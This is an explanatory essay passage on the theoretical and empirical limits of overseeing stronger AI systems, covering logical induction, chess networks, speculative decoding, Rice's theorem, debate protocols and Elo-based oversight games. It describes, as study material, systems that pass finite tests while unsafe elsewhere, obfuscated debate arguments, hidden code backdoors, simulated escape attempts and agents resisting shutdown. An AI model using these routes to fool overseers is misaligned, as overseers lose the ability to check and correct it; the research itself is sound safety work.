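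A valid coarse description can also be trivial. Israeli and Goldenfeld call rule 110 irreducible because it can carry out any computation, a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's definition. The pattern 01010 can appear in rule 110 only in the starting row. If a coarse cell is black for that pattern and white for everything else, the coarse row is white from the first coarse step onwards. The forecast is correct but gives almost no information about the computation.

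Two years later, Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* reported a better example, a 14-state automaton that can emulate every other cellular automaton. When its cells are grouped into blocks of two, it reduces to a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version tracks three kinds of persistent structure and omits the rest. However, the 14-state automaton's published design leaves parts of its rule table blank, and the result depends on Israeli and Goldenfeld's choice to fill the blanks with rules that leave the cell unchanged.

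They conjecture that nearly all cellular automata have a valid coarse description at a large enough scale. Their evidence is numerical, and much of it concerns trivial descriptions like the one for rule 110. They also point out that an observer can choose only among the coarse descriptions that the system makes valid. If harm depends on details that all of these omit, coarse-graining will not help an overseer predict it.

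### Learning the right odds

An overseer that cannot predict something exactly may still learn how often it happens. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs will output. It revises these probabilities every day while a slower process proves theorems.

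The probabilities act as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. A trader exploits the prices if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

Let φ₁, φ₂, … be statements that a fast program can write down and that the axioms eventually prove or refute. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true statements tends to p, both overall and in every infinite selection that a fast method can pick out, even one that uses the reasoner's own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for such a sequence

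Pₙ(φₙ) − p → 0,

where Pₙ(φₙ) is the probability that the reasoner gives on day n to the nth statement.

For example, let φₙ be the statement that a certain digit of π is 7, where the digit's position grows so quickly with n that the reasoner cannot compute the digit in time. If no fast method can pick out positions where 7 is more or less common, the reasoner eventually assigns each statement a probability of about 10%. Much later, when it has computed the digit, that statement's probability moves to 0% or 100%.

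To see why, suppose the price repeatedly fell to 6 cents, and a trader bought a share each time. The days with low prices are one of the selections in the definition, so a tenth of the statements on those days are still true, and each share costs 6 cents and pays 10 on average. A trader who limited the number of unsettled bets could make unlimited profits at limited risk, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

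A logical inductor also learns facts about outcomes that hold across a whole sequence. If a program only outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to predict that each new output will be one of these before it has time to run the program, even if it cannot usefully predict which one.

These results hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives the time a logical inductor will take to become confident of the statements that the axioms prove. Someone could set all its probabilities to zero on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor, so an overseer cannot rely on such a guarantee on any particular day.

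An overseer may also learn that a target fails on one task in a thousand without learning which tasks those are or whether the failures will happen together. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the statements in each group are either all true or all false, depending on a hard-to-compute digit of π. The correct probability for each statement is 50%, and a stronger version of the theorem shows that the reasoner learns it. But after a group of a billion true statements, most of the statements so far have been true, so the reasoner looks badly calibrated. Similarly, an overseer could have the right failure rate for a billion copies of a system and still see them all fail at once.

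### Chess networks that do not search

None of these theorems establishes how often a simple predictor matches a real system that computes much more. Chess is a good place to measure this, because engines normally examine huge numbers of positions and researchers can train neural networks to choose moves without doing so.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position from 10 million human games. This took about 8,864 days of engine time and produced 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. A network plays the legal move it scores highest, without looking at any later position. The table compares two of these networks with Stockfish and another engine,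 Leela Chess Zero. A system solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution.

| System | Searches ahead? | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | No | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
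| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

The large network comes within five percentage points of its teacher, Stockfish, on puzzles but is rated 412 points lower. By the Elo formula, it should score about 9% of the points against Stockfish. Some of its losses come from small errors that add up. When many moves look almost certain to win, the network may alternate between plans, which prolongs the game and gives it more chances to make a mistake.

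Exact agreement is much less common than the puzzle scores suggest. The 9-million-parameter network picked Stockfish's preferred move in about 63% of ordinary positions. If each match were independent, the two would agree on all 40 moves of a game about once in 100 million games. Smaller training sets give lower rates. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a network trained only to choose the next move matched Stockfish 22% of the time, and training a model to predict future moves as well raised this by 19 percentage points.

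Requiring a network to match Stockfish's top move is a harsh test when several moves are equally good, so *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also counts a move as correct if it is among Stockfish's top three, five or ten. An overseer who cares about the result of the game needs only a move about as good as Stockfish's, but the looser standard may occasionally count a losing move as correct.

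More recent networks solve more puzzles without search but still do worse on longer sequences. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) started with a newer Leela network trained to imitate search results. It solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles but only 77% of those that require checkmate in four moves. If errors were independent, 77% over four moves would mean about 94% accuracy per move. About two thousand further training steps of self-play without search raised the overall score to 94.9% and the checkmate-in-four score to 81%. In 71% of the original network's failures, the winning move was its second choice.

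A version trained on puzzles alone improved more at puzzles than any other version in the study, but lost about 260 rating points in actual play. A predictor can therefore get better at naming the right move in selected positions even as its results over whole games get worse.

A network sometimes predicts the outcome better than a deep search does. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position from a game that Leela won against Stockfish. The paper's largest network gave Leela a 40% chance of winning, 54% of drawing and 6% of losing. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation did not show that it had the worse position until several moves later.

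These networks show that predicting the result of a search does not always require carrying it out, but they are not clearly weaker overseers when measured by running time. The largest network needs roughly 1.3 trillion operations to score 30 legal moves, assuming about two operations per parameter for each of its 79 input symbols. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow. The networks also needed to train on billions of the engine's judgements before they could predict them.

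### Draft models

Language models provide a test in which the predictor uses much less computation than the system it predicts. A large model normally runs once for every token, or piece of text, it writes. In a technique called speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own.

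If the large model always writes its most likely token, it simply rejects any guess that differs. If it chooses tokens at random, let p(x) be the probability it gives to token x and q(x) the probability the draft model gives. The large model accepts a guess x with probability p(x)/q(x), or always if this ratio is above one. Overall, it accepts a guess with probability

Σ min(p(x), q(x)),

summed over all tokens. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability. The finished text then has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

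In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias measured how often a small draft model correctly guessed a large model's next token in English-to-German translation. The large model had 11 billion parameters and the draft model had 77 million. When the large model always wrote its most likely token, about 75% of the draft model's guesses were right. Even a simple table listing the most common successor to each token was right about 20% of the time.

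Agreement falls quickly over longer stretches. If each guess has an independent 75% chance of being right, the next seven are all right 13% of the time, and the next hundred are all right about three times in ten trillion. The draft model remains useful because the large model corrects each mistake before the next round of guesses. An overseer that had to forecast a whole answer would not get these corrections, and one early mistake could make the rest of its forecast diverge from the actual answer.

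Newer draft models do better partly because they have more access to the large model. *EAGLE-3* (Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small draft network that takes the large model's internal activations as input and proposes several alternative continuations at once. This makes text generation up to 6.5 times as fast, so on the most favourable task each run of the large model must have produced more than six tokens on average.

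### Typical agreement and worst-case theorems

The theorems about unpredictable targets all allow high rates of agreement. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees errors on only a tiny fraction of questions, and Wilber designed his targets to be hard to predict. Translation models are not designed to contradict their draft models, and much of their output follows from grammar and common phrases that a small model has also learned.

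The measurements do not show that the remaining disagreements are harmless. Suppose a large model writes a 100-token answer in which 95 tokens are routine and five give the result of a long calculation. A draft model could match 95% of the answer and still get the whole result wrong. The agreement rate also depends on what people ask for. If users asked only for long calculations, the rate would fall sharply even if neither model changed.

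## Checking a property without predicting behaviour

An overseer that cannot predict a target's answer may still be able to check it. Suppose a target receives a 600-digit number and returns its two 300-digit prime factors. An overseer with an ordinary computer has no known way to find these factors in a reasonable time, but it can multiply them in a fraction of a second and compare the product with the original number. The overseer does not need the target's code to do this, and the check is just as reliable if the target is a superintelligence.

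Program length, logical depth and the time-bounded measures concern how hard it is to produce or predict a string, but not how hard it is to check one that somebody else has produced.

The multiplication checks a single answer. Most published impossibility theorems about AI safety concern the more ambitious task of deciding whether a program will behave safely on every possible input.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

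In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, D runs forever. Otherwise, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, so H cannot exist.

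Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have. To see why, suppose a checker could decide whether any given program is safe, and that a program which does nothing counts as safe. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program that runs M on w, ignores the result and then does something unsafe. The new program is safe if and only if M never stops on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

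*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses Rice's theorem to show that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a program like the one above to show that no method can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever resist correction or shutdown.

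We can test whether such a theorem supports Vinge's principle by asking whether it would still hold if the overseer were stronger than the target. Rice's theorem would still hold, because the checker in the proof can be as long and as fast as we like, and the target can be very simple. For example, a program of a few hundred bits might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and do something harmful if it finds one. The program is no more capable than a pocket calculator, but nobody can tell whether it is safe until someone settles the conjecture. Rice's theorem therefore limits all general methods of verification, and its measure is computability, with no limit on size or time.

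Nayebi also considers overseers with an oracle, a black box that solves problems no program can solve. The problem remains undecidable, but only because the targets in this version can use the same oracle. If the overseer alone had an oracle for the halting problem, it could determine whether a search for the target's first harmful action would ever stop.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that any sufficiently expressive AI system will be unpredictable. It bases this on Turing's theorem and on Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in a given formal system. But a laptop is already expressive enough for these theorems to apply, so they do not distinguish a strong system from a weak one.

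### Hasan's complexity threshold

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) measures the complexity of a case by program length. Each case is a string containing an input, the AI system's output and the policy that the output must follow. A verifier certifies a case by proving in a fixed formal system that the output complies with the policy. Hasan concludes that every sound verifier, meaning one that proves only true statements, has a complexity threshold beyond which it cannot certify every compliant case.

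This conclusion rests on a theorem that, for all large enough n, the formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies and K(x) > n". The proof uses the same search as Legg's limit on proofs about predictors. If the system could prove such a statement, a program of about c + log₂ n bits, where c depends on the system, could search for the proof and output x. For large n, this program is shorter than n bits, so K(x) < n and the system would have proved a false statement.

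Gregory Chaitin used this argument in 1974 to show that a formal system cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any x once n is large enough. If the rules and the search take 10,000 bits, the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity much above 10,000 bits, although almost all million-bit strings do.

Hasan's proof does not depend on what compliance means, and it would still work if we replaced "x complies" with "x contains a 1". The statement is unprovable because its second half, that x is complex, is unprovable. "x complies" may still be provable on its own. Suppose the policy is that a car must not exceed 50 km/h. A case might include a million bits of noisy camera data, which would give it a complexity of about a million bits. For every compliant case, the verifier can still read the chosen speed, compare it with 50 and prove that the case complies, even though it can never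 prove that any of these cases is complex.

So the threshold applies to proofs of complexity and does not limit certification of policies that a program can check. Every formal system whose proofs a program can list has such a threshold, regardless of which party is stronger, though an overseer with more axioms may have a higher one.

### Verifiers that test finitely many inputs

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can reliably certify AGI as safe, where AGI means a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, and another part concerns bounded verifiers, which judge a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs.

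For any such verifier, Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that behaves safely on the test inputs and unsafely on all others. A verifier that approves any system passing its tests will approve this one. If the verifier changes its tests at each stage, the system can rewrite itself to pass the new ones, so the verifier keeps approving a system that is never safe.

This would also be true of a stronger overseer, since the proof works for any finite number of tests. The target does not have to be intelligent either, because it is a list of test inputs and a rule for everything else. The result depends on how many inputs the verifier covers and whether it can read the code, where the list would be visible.

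The target must also have the tests in advance. If the verifier chose inputs at random from a large range, a system that was unsafe on everything outside a short list would almost certainly fail the first test. Five hundred random tests would have about a 99% chance of catching a system that is unsafe on 1% of inputs, but would almost certainly miss one that is unsafe on one input in a trillion.

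Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, to show that under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next change to itself will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe unless it has stopped changing what it computes. This does not follow, because a theorem about all programs does not rule out proofs about particular ones. For example, a chess program might rewrite its move-choosing routine every night but pass each move through a legality check that it cannot alter. Its play would keep changing, but we could still prove that it will never make an illegal move.

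Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns a tower of self-modifying supervisors, each capable enough to audit the one below. The same undecidability appears at every level, so this argument also implies that the obstacle is not the overseer's weakness.

### Finite behaviour

Melo and colleagues propose requiring every AI model to stop after finitely many steps, but this would not be enough to make safety decidable. For any program M, we can write a target that, on input n, runs M for n steps and misbehaves if M has stopped by then. The target stops on every input, but it is safe on all of them exactly when M never stops. Deciding whether the target is safe would still require solving the halting problem.

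If the length of the inputs is also limited, the overseer can in principle run the target on all of them. Covering every 30-bit input takes about a billion runs, and every 300-bit input about 10⁹⁰. The overseer's strength now matters, because a faster overseer can check more cases. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking a single finite system is decidable, but points out that it probably takes an infeasible amount of time in the worst case. The relevant measure is running time, as it was for predicting a target from its code.

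Nayebi states that a verifier can decide in randomised polynomial time whether an agent is safe over a limited number of steps, where "safe" means that the probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero. A verifier cannot establish that by sampling. Consider a target that guesses a 256-bit key at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. It is unsafe by this definition, but no feasible number of runs would reveal it. A thousand runs without misbehaviour show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

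### Requiring the target to supply a proof

An overseer can avoid Rice's theorem by running only programs that come with a proof of their safety. It doesn't have to decide whether every program is safe, because it can reject safe programs that lack a proof. Checking a formal proof is mechanical and takes time roughly in proportion to the proof's length, so a weak overseer can check a proof that only a much stronger target could have found. Melo and colleagues suggest building AI systems from a finite set of operations that people have already proved to be aligned.

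Hasan recommends proofs of this kind as a way around the complexity threshold. They cannot overcome a limit on what the formal system can prove, because a case is already certifiable in Hasan's model if a proof of it exists, but they move the work of finding the proof from the overseer to the target. Gumbau Mezquita notes that this prevents the target from taking safe actions whose proofs are too long.

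### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no short written proof, but a weak verifier can still check them by questioning the party that makes them, called the prover. In an interactive proof, an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and any prover, however powerful, has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

Suppose g is a polynomial in 100 variables in which no variable has a power above 3. The prover claims that the sum of g over all assignments of 0 or 1 to the variables is s. This sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, too many for the verifier to add up. The verifier asks for a polynomial h in the first variable alone, which should equal the sum of g over the other 99 variables, and checks that h(0) + h(1) = s. It then picks a random number r and asks the prover to show that h(r) equals the sum of g over the other 99 variables when the first is set to r.

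If s is wrong, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at three points at most, so h(r) will also be wrong unless r is one of them. After 100 rounds no sum remains, and the verifier computes a single value of g itself. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 2⁶¹, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability less than one in 10¹⁵. The method works because the prover cannot predict the verifier's random numbers.

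Adi Shamir used this technique to prove that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. The prover in Shamir's theorem may also need exponential time. In later protocols, a polynomial-time prover can convince a much faster verifier that the prover has carried out a long computation correctly.

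These protocols require an exact mathematical definition of the computation. But an overseer may care about a question that only human judgement can settle, such as whether a contract clause is fair. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore treats human judgement as an oracle, and notes that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that use an arbitrary oracle.

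If the final answer depends on whether the number of "yes" judgements among a million is odd or even, a prover can reverse it by lying about one judgement. A verifier that checks a thousand of them has only a 0.1% chance of finding the lie. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that, for this reason, no interactive proof with a single prover can handle all computations that use an oracle.

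### Debate

A second prover can find the lie and point it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. It showed that with perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can decide the same problems as Shamir's verifier, even when the computation uses an oracle. But the honest debater might need exponential time.

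The 2023 protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove this requirement. In the simplest one, prover A writes out every step of a computation, including what a human would say at each step that needs a judgement. Prover B names one step it considers wrong, and the overseer checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, an honest prover needs time proportional to T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time. The overseer needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is.

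*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a circuit with s logic gates, one debater writes down the value of every gate and the other gives the number of a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, and three gate values. For a circuit of about a trillion gates, the judge therefore reads 43 bits. The paper also proves that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

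Human judgements vary, so the 2023 paper also covers judgements that are yes or no with some probability. In its example, an AI system reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because it predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in the study. If the other system objects, the overseer asks raters and compares their answers with the prediction.

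This version also assumes that small errors in the judgements do not accumulate. If changing the probability of every judgement by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of judgements needed grows with K² and does not depend on T. That number can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the overseer would need about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used a computer to check a version with different constants.

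Both versions assume that the provers can predict human judgements accurately, and that a person could in principle verify the argument by reading every step. The provers must also be able to write out every step.

### Obfuscated arguments

If the full argument is too long to write out, the debaters can split the question into smaller claims and examine only some of them. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one that contains an error nobody can find.

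For example, two debaters might argue over whether the product of two large primes is prime. Both can run a quick test that shows it is not, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into a million intervals, and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. If it guesses, it will almost certainly choose a true claim and lose. The problem also arose in experimental debates that were not designed to produce it.

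*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The prover still divides the question into claims, but the opponent, called the estimator, only gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover must then choose a claim and label its probability too high or too low. The prover and estimator repeat this with smaller claims until a human can judge one directly.

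In a simple case, one of q claims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 1 − 1/q of being true. The prover will probably choose a true claim, and it gains very little because the estimate for that claim is off by only 1/q. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, and that finding those probabilities takes a limited number of calls to the prover's program.

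An honest prover can win only if it knows the answer to every claim it makes and its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. This definition comes from a 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the main theorem. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. This argument has a ρ of 4. A chain of a thousand steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 1,000. If the argument is not stable enough, the protocol may reject a true conclusion, but a dishonest prover still gains nothing.

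The guarantee requires much more computation as arguments get longer. If each claim splits into q smaller ones and this happens d times, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1). The estimator's errors must be smaller than this reward, and the computation it needs grows with 2^(3q) and with the inverse square of the permitted error. With q and d both equal to 10 and ρ equal to 4, the bound is more than 10²² calls to the prover, while the full argument has only about 10¹⁰ steps. The protocol can save work over writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q.

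### Checking a single prover

Debate also needs one of the two systems to argue honestly. Chen and colleagues question whether that is realistic, and whether both systems will be equally capable. They show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. The overseer can then check a random sample of the judgements the prover reports. If ε is 1% and more than 1% of the reported judgements are false, a thousand checks have a more than 99.99% chance of finding a false one. If 1% or fewer are false, the result is still correct. The overseer must also check that the rest of the computation follows from these judgements, and the protocol uses an interactive proof for this.

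Another version replaces human judgement with a low-degree polynomial, and the overseer needs only one query. This suits a computation that uses a database, because the database can be extended to such a polynomial.

| Protocol | What the stronger party must compute | What the overseer must do | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's interactive proof | Possibly an exponentially long computation | Run for polynomial time, with random bits the prover cannot predict | The computation has an exact definition |
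| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | The full computation, with every step written out | Obtain a number of judgements that does not grow with T | One prover is honest, both can predict human judgements, and small errors do not add up |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | Answers to every claim it makes, and for the estimator, probabilities the prover cannot fault | Judge one claim at the end | The honest prover has a stable argument |
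| Chen and colleagues | The full computation and a proof that it is correct | Check about 1/ε judgements | The result survives errors in a fraction ε of the judgements |

The fastest protocols by Chen and colleagues also assume that the prover cannot break certain kinds of cryptography. A target strong enough to break them could cheat. Some of the slower protocols are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

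### Measuring oversight with Elo ratings

The proofs leave open how well actual overseers perform. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Elo ratings instead of a measure of complexity. Language models played games in which one model, the Guard, acts as overseer and another, the Houdini, tries to defeat it. Each model received a separate rating for each role. The paper then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer.

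The researchers expected a model's performance in a game to stay flat until it is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability no longer helps. They tested this with a game in which players take turns to count upwards by one to four numbers, and the first to say 21 wins. The first player can win by saying 1 and then always stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once a model has found this strategy, a more capable one can do no better. The results broadly followed the expected shape.

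Engels and colleagues then used four games closer to real oversight to estimate the overseer's chance of success against a target rated 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction that the target has put into a program | 10.0% |
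| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who chose at random would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is hardly better than guessing.

These figures come from lines fitted to the results and allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. Suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and the game favours neither side. One step across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each but only about 6% of the time together, so adding a step lowers the chance of success. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, one step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps together succeed 58% of the time.

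The effect of greater ability depended on the game. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, the target's rating rose faster than the overseer's, mainly because stronger models more often produced working backdoors. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

Engels and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now far behind the best systems, and only prompted them to act as adversaries. The percentages may therefore be quite different for current models, or for a model with a real aim of its own. Elo ratings also do not show why an overseer loses. In debates about an article, for instance, the judge could not read it, so a low rating could reflect missing information as well as lower ability.
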